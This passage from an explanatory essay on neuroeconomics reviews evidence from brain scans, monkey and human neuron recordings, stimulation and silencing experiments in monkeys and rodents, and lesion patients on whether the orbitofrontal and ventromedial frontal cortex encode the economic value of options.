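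It is also unclear how the scans relate to the monkey recordings. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that scans often show value signals closer to the middle of the brain than the neurons recorded in monkeys, in areas with quite different connections. This mismatch may be due to differences between the species or to the monkeys' long training. Scans also work poorly in the central orbitofrontal cortex, so they may miss activity there.

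The later paper *Economic value in the Brain* combined 24 fMRI studies with 731 participants, in which people stated the most they would pay for an item. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought the item at that price if it was no higher than their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Activity again rose with value in the ventral striatum, and also in parts of the frontal lobe further to the side than Bartra and colleagues' valuation area.

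Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, which lets researchers measure brain activity more directly. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, such patients repeatedly said how much they valued various snacks. Fast electrical activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the value of the snack on offer. At other orbitofrontal sites, the activity also depended on the value of snacks the patient had seen earlier. Human brains may therefore track present value and keep a separate record of recent values, which could help a person adjust to the range on offer.

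Each of these electrodes picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Recordings of single human neurons are much rarer. In 2011 Rick Jenison and colleagues recorded from patients deciding whether to buy food, and found 16 neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, whose firing varied linearly with the items' values. The result makes the monkey evidence more relevant to people, but 16 neurons are too few to show that humans have the same three kinds of response as the monkeys in the juice experiment.

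### Testing neurons against the continuity axiom

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) ran a stricter test on amygdala neurons in two male macaques, reported in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*. They used the procedure that gave Ravi's weekend in Wales a utility of 0.7, with amounts of juice as the prizes. They found the chance of winning at which a monkey chose a gamble as often as a guaranteed amount of juice, and then the chance at which a neuron responded equally to the two.

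Suppose a monkey can have 0.3 ml of juice for certain or a gamble that pays 0.6 ml or nothing. The two options pay the same on average when the chance of winning is 50%, but both monkeys tended to like risk, so this one might be indifferent at 40%. A neuron that follows the average amount of juice should respond equally to the two options at 50%, while one that follows the monkey's own values should do so at 40%. Both neurons would fire more for bigger prizes and better chances, so we couldn't tell them apart just by finding that their activity is correlated with value.

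Passing the continuity axiom is not impressive in itself, because any neuron that responds more strongly as the chance of winning rises may, at some chance, respond equally to the gamble and the certain juice. As Grabenhorst and colleagues acknowledge, the important result is whether this happens at the same chance of winning that makes the monkey indifferent between the two.

In the first task, the monkeys made no choices. They saw one picture showing the chance of a reward, then one showing its size. Of 156 neurons, 27 tracked the chance, 39 tracked the size and only ten tracked both. The researchers compared how strongly, on average, the chance-tracking neurons responded to gambles and the size-tracking neurons responded to guaranteed amounts. The response to the gamble was lower when the monkey disliked the gamble, higher when the monkey preferred it, and about the same when the monkey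 was indifferent. This suggests that the components of value were on matching scales, but the responses to gambles and to guaranteed amounts came from different neurons.

The second task involved real choices and gave more direct evidence. When the first option appeared, 28 of 233 neurons responded to both the chance and the size of the reward. In 16 of these, the neuron's indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's across different sets of options. The differences between the two averaged less than one percentage point but had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so the match is much better for the group than for any particular neuron.

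Grabenhorst and colleagues didn't test independence, the axiom that many people violate in Allais's problem. If 0.6 ml has utility 1 and 0.3 ml has utility 0.4, expected utility theory implies that raising the chance of winning from 50% to 75% adds 0.25 to the value of a gamble on the larger prize and only 0.1 to a gamble on the smaller one. Only 20 of the 233 neurons showed a significant interaction of this general kind between chance and size when the first option appeared in the choice task. The experiment also wasn't designed to detect the decision weights of prospect theory, which described one monkey's choices better than expected utility theory did. All the rewards were juice, so the results don't show whether the same neurons would encode the values of juice and a very different good on one scale.

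### What else the activity could represent

Hayden and Niv doubt that most of these recordings show value. The neurons might instead represent the identity of each option. Suppose a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three juices, for reasons unrelated to value. The three rates can fall in six possible orders. One matches the monkey's preferences and another is the reverse, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value, with firing that either rises or falls as value increases.

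This objection is strong against experiments with only a few options. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, for example, could tell from a monkey's orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice a picture stood for, but the activity might have represented four distinct outcomes without placing them on a scale. The objection is weaker against the original juice experiment, where the activity of a chosen value neuron had to match a U-shaped curve across many combinations of juice type and amount. It also does not easily explain the effects of satiety, because a juice has the same identity when the monkey is full.

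Attention is harder to rule out. A valuable option attracts attention, makes an animal move more vigorously and causes more surprise if it fails to arrive. Researchers can control for some of these effects. One of Grabenhorst and colleagues' monkeys licked in anticipation of juice. When the researchers controlled for licking, five of the monkey's 48 recorded neurons still tracked the chance of reward, down from six. But an animal can attend to something without licking or looking at it, and researchers can't fully control for that.

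Hayden and Niv use honeybees to show how a signal can correlate with value without measuring it. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout checks only three or four of them, and badly, before signalling to the others. The sites then compete for supporters, and those with more supporters attract more. Someone recording the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee had worked out what any site was worth. But the signals are rough scores that influence the choice, so a defender of the encoded reading might think a brain that worked this way fits that reading.

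A deeper difficulty is that researchers can check the recordings only against choices. In experiments by Tom Schonberg and colleagues, people came to prefer certain items after training that affected their attention but left the items unchanged. Later work found that activity in value-related areas changed too. The activity may follow preference rather than value, or the training may have made the items worth more to these people. If we define value by what people choose, we can't distinguish these possibilities. Hayden and Niv call this lack of an outside standard the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

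*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* replies with evidence from monkeys. Once researchers have found neurons that reliably follow the values inferred from choices, they can use those neurons to estimate values in other situations, including ones where choices are biased. For example, when researchers offered monkeys two juices in turn, the monkeys favoured the second. If the second juice had become more valuable to them, the offer value neurons should have responded to it more strongly. Instead, the bias appeared while the brain was comparing the options. The values measured from neurons can therefore differ from those implied by the monkeys' choices, as Hayden and Niv demand. But this conclusion assumes that the neurons still measure value in the new situation, which a sceptic would question.

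### Adding two small drinks together

Hayden and Niv propose a test that relies less on choices. Researchers would train a monkey on one picture that stands for 0.1 ml of juice and another that stands for 0.2 ml. They would then show two 0.1 ml offers together for the first time. If the neurons represent value, their response to the new combination should resemble their response to the 0.2 ml picture. There is no reason to expect this if they represent the identity of each option. Hayden and Niv would find the result more convincing if the response stayed the same after the monkey came to prefer one of the pictures just because it was familiar.

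In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had made this comparison. The comparison would be a good test of whether neurons represent identity, but a neuron that tracked the total volume of juice would also pass. Using two juices would solve that problem. If one unit of juice A is worth 4.1 units of juice B, and the values add up, then one unit of A plus four units of B is worth 8.1 units of B, almost the same as two units of A, which are worth 8.2. The two offers differ in taste and volume, so an equal response to them would be much harder to explain without value.

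In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 artificial neural networks to choose between such bundles, among other tasks. The networks learned to add up the values of the goods, and they developed units resembling the offer value, chosen value and taste neurons in monkeys. When the researchers cut the connections between the units, the networks could no longer choose, but they still carried information about value. This shows that a circuit can compute values in one step and compare them in another. The experiment doesn't show that monkeys add values, because the researchers based the networks' rewards on these totals.

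Experiments with real bundles come closer to Hayden and Niv's test. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page on Wolfram Schultz's website, describes monkeys choosing between bundles of two rewards. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles that a monkey liked equally, even when the amounts of juice were different, and more strongly to a bundle it preferred, even if that bundle contained less of one reward. These neurons seem to combine two goods into one signal. But the researchers found out which bundles a monkey liked equally by watching it choose between them. In Hayden and Niv's test, the prediction would come from the bundle's parts, before the monkey had ever chosen that bundle.

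## What happens to choice when the brain is damaged or stimulated

A neuron can track the value of juice without affecting what a monkey chooses, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving the car. The brain also needs value signals for learning and for directing attention, so a recording alone can't show that a signal drives choice. To test that, we have to change the signal and see whether the choices change.

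Researchers can add activity with an electric current, silence neurons for a few seconds, or study people who have lost part of the brain. Worse choices aren't strong evidence, because almost any disturbance to the brain might cause them. A shift towards one option is much more convincing if researchers predicted it from what the neurons represent.

### Adding value with an electric current

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, stimulated the brains of three rhesus monkeys, two in each of two experiments. They could not run the ideal test, which was to stimulate only the neurons that represent the value of juice A and check whether the monkey chose A more often. This would be possible in many parts of the cortex, because neighbouring neurons there represent the same thing. But in the orbitofrontal cortex, as Ballesta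 and colleagues explained in an interview, a current excites both the neurons that support choosing A and those that support choosing the other juice.

They solved this problem by using the way these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose offers of A are worth up to ten units of B, while offers of B go up to four units, so that an extra unit of value adds two spikes per second in the neurons for A and five in the neurons for B. A current that adds one spike per second to both groups is then equivalent to raising A's value by 0.5 and B's by 0.2. A monkey that was indifferent between one unit of A and two of B should now want about 2.3 units of B in place of one unit of A. If B had the wider range, the same current should favour B.

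Ballesta and colleagues applied a current of 50 microamps (millionths of an ampere) for one second while both offers were on the screen, in about half the trials of each session. Over 96 sessions, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the difference in range and the size of the shift was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in range accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift between sessions. The monkeys also responded faster in trials with the current, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more.

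A referee suggested another explanation in the *Peer Review File* published with the study. The current may have confused the monkeys, so they fell back on the juice they usually chose, which tended to be the one with the wider range. To check, Ballesta and colleagues looked only at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often. The shift was still there and, if anything, larger.

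In the other experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other and received a stronger current, usually 125 microamps, during one of them. This made them less likely to choose the offer that was on the screen at the time. This may be because the neurons for the visible juice were already firing fast, so the current increased their activity less than it did for the neurons for the other juice. The monkeys' choices also became more variable, but only when the current came during the second offer. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that the current disrupted the comparison of the two values, which can't begin until the second offer appears.

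The referees' main doubt was about these strong currents. A strong current can excite nerve fibres that only pass through an area, so the disruption might have happened elsewhere in the brain. Ballesta and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because silencing neurons in mice with light, which doesn't affect passing fibres, had also made choices more variable. A follow-up study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022), found that weak currents during the second offer could also make choices more variable, without changing the values of the juices. Weak currents spread less, so this finding makes the doubt less serious.

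The doubt applies much less to the experiment with 50 microamps. If the current had disrupted some other area, there would be no obvious reason for choices to shift towards the juice with the wider range. For a monkey choosing between two juices, this shift is the best evidence so far for the encoded reading, because it suggests that the value signals help to cause the choice. But the prediction relied on the neurons adapting to the range, so they don't hold one fixed number for each juice.

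In WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, Padoa-Schioppa says the same circuit probably underlies people's choices of careers and spouses. That may be true, but an experiment with juice can't show it, and experiments with rats have cast doubt on the circuit's role even in choices between foods.

### Silencing neurons in rats

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues gave six rats a version of the monkeys' task. The rats chose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. The researchers had used a virus to make neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex produce a protein that silences them under green light, so they could switch the neurons off while a rat was considering an offer.

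On average, the rats traded about 1.65 pellets of the less preferred flavour for one of the other, whether the light was on or off. If this area held the values of the flavours, a rat without it might trade them one for one. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth in the exchange rate. The rats' choices didn't become more variable either.

The rats' exchange rates also remained consistent with one another. If a rat treats one bacon pellet as worth two banana pellets, and one banana pellet as worth 1.5 grape pellets, it should treat one bacon pellet as worth three grape pellets. The rats came close to meeting this ratio with the area silenced, as they did normally.

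The light did silence the neurons. When four of the rats had to press a lever more and more times for each pellet, they gave up sooner with the area silenced, though they ate as much as usual from a bowl. Gardner and colleagues had earlier silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which hadn't changed rats' choices between pellets either. They conclude that several brain circuits can support such choices in parallel, at least in well-trained animals.

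In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what the value signals in rats are for. This is difficult in most experiments because animals learn about the same options they choose between. In their task, a rat first chose between two ports by poking its nose into one. One choice led to the left outcome port 80% of the time, and the other led to the right outcome port equally often. The rat then had to enter whichever outcome port lit up. One outcome port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every so often.

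A rat that plans can work out the value of its first choice from the values of the outcome ports. If the left outcome port is currently the better one, the first choice that usually leads there is rewarded with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The other choice is rewarded 32% of the time. Because the rat learns the values of the outcome ports but chooses between the first two ports, researchers can check which of these values the neurons track.

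Of 477 recorded units, each representing one or more neurons, 36% tracked the value of the outcome port, 13% tracked the value of the option the rat chose, and only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two choices. Miller and colleagues then used light to silence the area in nine other rats. When they silenced it as a rat reached the outcome port, the rat's next choice showed less sign of planning, but they found no effect when they silenced it while the rat was choosing.

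Silencing the area during an outcome reduced the influence of the two previous outcomes on the rat's next choice, but not the influence of that outcome itself. This suggests that the signal helps carry the rat's old estimate of a port's value into its new one. Suppose a rat normally averages its old estimate with the latest reward. If the reward is 1, an old estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.8 and an old estimate of 0.2 becomes 0.6. Now suppose that, with the area silenced, the old estimate counts for only a tenth of the new one, the reward still counts for half, and a neutral value of 0.5 makes up the rest. The new estimates are then 0.76 and 0.72, so the difference due to earlier outcomes has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.04, although the latest reward has the same weight as before.

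The title's "not choice" is a little too strong. The journal's reviewers asked Miller and colleagues to soften the claim that the area isn't needed for choice. One reviewer noted that the signals about the available choices were weak but statistically significant, and that a brain area can have more than one function.

The study also gives us no reason to think that rats choose without using values, which limits how much it counts against the encoded reading. In the model that best fits the rats' behaviour, they compare the values of their options before choosing. They seem to make this comparison outside the orbitofrontal cortex, using estimates that this area helped to keep up to date. The study is therefore evidence about where the brain uses values to choose.

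### Why the animal experiments disagree

A difference between rodent and primate brains can't fully explain why the results in rats and monkeys differed. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, which Ballesta and colleagues cited in their defence, found that silencing the lateral orbital area severely disrupted choices between juices. The exchange rates changed erratically and the choices became more variable, so the mice resembled monkeys more than rats.

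The researchers may also have studied brain areas that don't correspond across species. Ballesta and colleagues stimulated a central part of the monkey orbitofrontal cortex (areas 11 and 13). According to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, the area that monkeys and people need for learning which choice led to which outcome lies further to the side. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rat orbitofrontal cortex may perform the functions of both areas. This could explain why they found so much activity related to learning, but not why silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex changed mice's choices between juices without affecting rats' choices between pellets.

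The type of choice could also matter. The orbitofrontal cortex may be more important when an animal has to compare different goods, and both of Miller and colleagues' options led to the same drop of water. But Gardner and colleagues offered their rats pellets that differed in flavour. They suggest that the area matters more when choices are new or changing, whereas their rats had months of practice. The monkeys also had plenty of practice, yet the current still shifted their choices.

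Another possibility is that stimulating an area and silencing it test different things. Suppose five brain areas each estimate that a juice is worth 10, and the animal chooses based on the average. If a current pushes one estimate up to 15, the average rises to 11. If we silence that area instead, the average of the other four is still 10. An area can therefore influence choices even if the animal can manage without it. Other regions could supply such estimates. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists three others that carry value signals, and notes that interfering with each of them also affects decisions.

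The encoded reading allows for several copies of a value, since it doesn't require the brain to keep its values in one place. It would be harder to defend if the parallel circuits worked in different ways, with one following habits, for example, and another predicting outcomes. Gardner and colleagues think this is likely. Silencing one area at a time can't show whether the brain has several copies of the same value or several different ways of choosing.

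### Patients with less consistent choices

Most of the evidence in people comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex. In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that these patients violated GARP more often than healthy people. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* suggests, based on this and similar findings, that the region is necessary for consistent choice.

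The violations may occur because the patients have lost the values that kept their choices in order, or because they still have those values but choose less reliably. Suppose Maya ranks cake above tart and tart above fruit salad. She picks the better dessert 80% of the time when the two are next to each other in her ranking, and 95% of the time when they are cake and fruit salad. If we offer her each pair once, her three choices will form a circle, such as cake over tart, tart over fruit salad, and fruit salad over cake, about 7% of the time. If an injury leaves her ranking unchanged but makes her choices noisier, so that these figures fall to 70% and 85%, she will choose in a circle about 15% of the time.

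Yu and colleagues tested both explanations with 13 patients who had ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people. In one part, participants saw every pair from a list of 10 or 11 options once. In another, they saw every pair from a list of five options 15 times, to check whether a mixture of rankings fitted the participants' choice percentages.

| Group | Cyclical choices | Significant violations of the mixture model |
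|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 9.93% | 0 of 39 tests |
| Other frontal damage | 9.09% | 1 of 30 tests |
| Healthy | 5.71% | 5 of 60 tests |

The patients with ventromedial damage made more cyclical choices than healthy people, as in earlier studies, but they never significantly violated the mixture model. If they had lost their rankings and were following unrelated rules for different pairs, some of them should have repeatedly made the same cycle of choices. Someone who always chooses cake over tart, tart over fruit salad, and fruit salad over cake fails the test badly. Maya passes it even after her injury, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.85 is 0.55, which is below the limit of 1.

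However, the zero in the table is weak evidence, because even someone tossing a coin would nearly always pass this test. The choices of one patient with many circles provide some evidence that the patients weren't choosing at random. This patient chose each of their three favourite artworks over their least favourite all 15 times, and the fourth artwork over it 93% of the time. Among the top four, the patient picked the higher-ranked artwork only 53% to 67% of the time, so some preferences were very firm and others very weak. Another patient's percentages all fell between 53% and 73%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

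Yu and colleagues also used response times to estimate how noisy each person's decisions were. In their model, evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The fluctuations were larger in patients with ventromedial damage (0.12 on the model's scale) than in healthy people (0.09), but the pull of the preferred option didn't differ significantly between the groups. When patients chose against their own average ranking, they also did so faster, taking 4.8 seconds compared with 6.4 for healthy people, as the model predicts when there is more noise.

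This supports the view that ventromedial damage makes values noisier without removing them, but the model assumes that each person has a ranking, so it can't prove that they do. Noise also doesn't explain everything, because patients with other frontal damage made almost as many cyclical choices, yet their estimated fluctuations were the smallest of the three groups, at 0.07.

*Selective alteration of human value decisions with medial frontal tDCS is predicted by changes in attractor dynamics* reports supporting evidence from healthy people. Researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over the ventromedial area. People then chose the option with the higher estimated value 8 percentage points less often than without stimulation, and their choices became noisier. Stimulating an area further to the side had almost no effect on accuracy.

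Stimulation can sometimes push people's choices in one direction, as it did in the monkeys. In *Beta and theta oscillations track effort and previous reward in the human basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex during decision making*, one participant was offered rewards in return for effort. With stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, the participant accepted more offers, giving more weight to the reward and less to the effort. This is closer to changing a value than to adding noise, but the result comes from only one person.

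Ventromedial damage usually has a small effect on how consistently people choose. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of patient studies, notes that researchers don't always find an effect and that patients can still make decisions readily. The options in these studies may have been too simple to reveal the region's main contribution. In *Under construction*, Vaidya and Fellows (2020) conclude that ventromedial, orbitofrontal and lateral frontal areas are important for judging value when options are complex, so someone who can still choose between chocolate bars may have much more trouble choosing a flat.

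Brain damage can reduce some biases. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (2021), Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues asked people to choose the option more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people's bets depended partly on their previous bets, and patients with medial prefrontal damage showed less of this bias. The region may therefore bring in context that shifts a healthy person's values from one choice to the next.

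On the encoded reading, these studies suggest that the ventromedial region helps keep values steady but isn't the only place that stores them. If the patients' rankings come from stored values, those values survived damage to the region where scans most reliably show value signals. Otherwise, the patients must choose in some other way that keeps their choices roughly in order.

### Patients who keep choosing a food they no longer want

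Unlike these tests, the experiment in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Reber, Feinstein and colleagues, 2017) changed what the options were worth to the patients. Six patients with ventromedial damage learned that one button delivered a sweet food and another a savoury one, which they liked about equally. They then ate as much as they could of one of the foods. Afterwards, they could press either button as often as they wanted, but they knew they would have to eat everything they collected.

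Healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage pressed less for the food they had just eaten. Patients with ventromedial damage pressed for it as often as before, even though they, like the others, rated it as less desirable. They had also learned without trouble which button delivered which food.

If Nadia had this kind of damage, she might eat cake until she was sick of it, say truthfully that she didn't want any more, and keep pressing the button for cake. She could only say this if her brain had up-to-date information about how much she wanted cake, but that information wouldn't affect what she did. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection in the primate orbitofrontal cortex* describes a similar problem in patients with frontal damage who can correctly explain a rule or social convention and then break it. The paper suggests that the process that selects these patients'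 goals has poor access to what they know about outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are.

Here the encoded reading would clearly fail for a particular choice, because the person represents the food's value but doesn't act on it. The same result would support the encoded reading for healthy people, because they did adjust their choices when the food lost its appeal, and the patients' failure to do so suggests that this adjustment depends on the ventromedial region.

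Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, point out a weakness in the experiment. The machines kept delivering food during the final test, so healthy people could have learned then that one button now produced something they didn't want. The patients might have failed because they were slow to change any habit, and such patients are known to have trouble when the rewards for two options swap. Manohar and Akam propose a further test in which one button stops delivering food. If the patients kept pressing it, their problem would be general inflexibility. If they stopped, it would be much more likely that their current desires specifically no longer influenced their choices.
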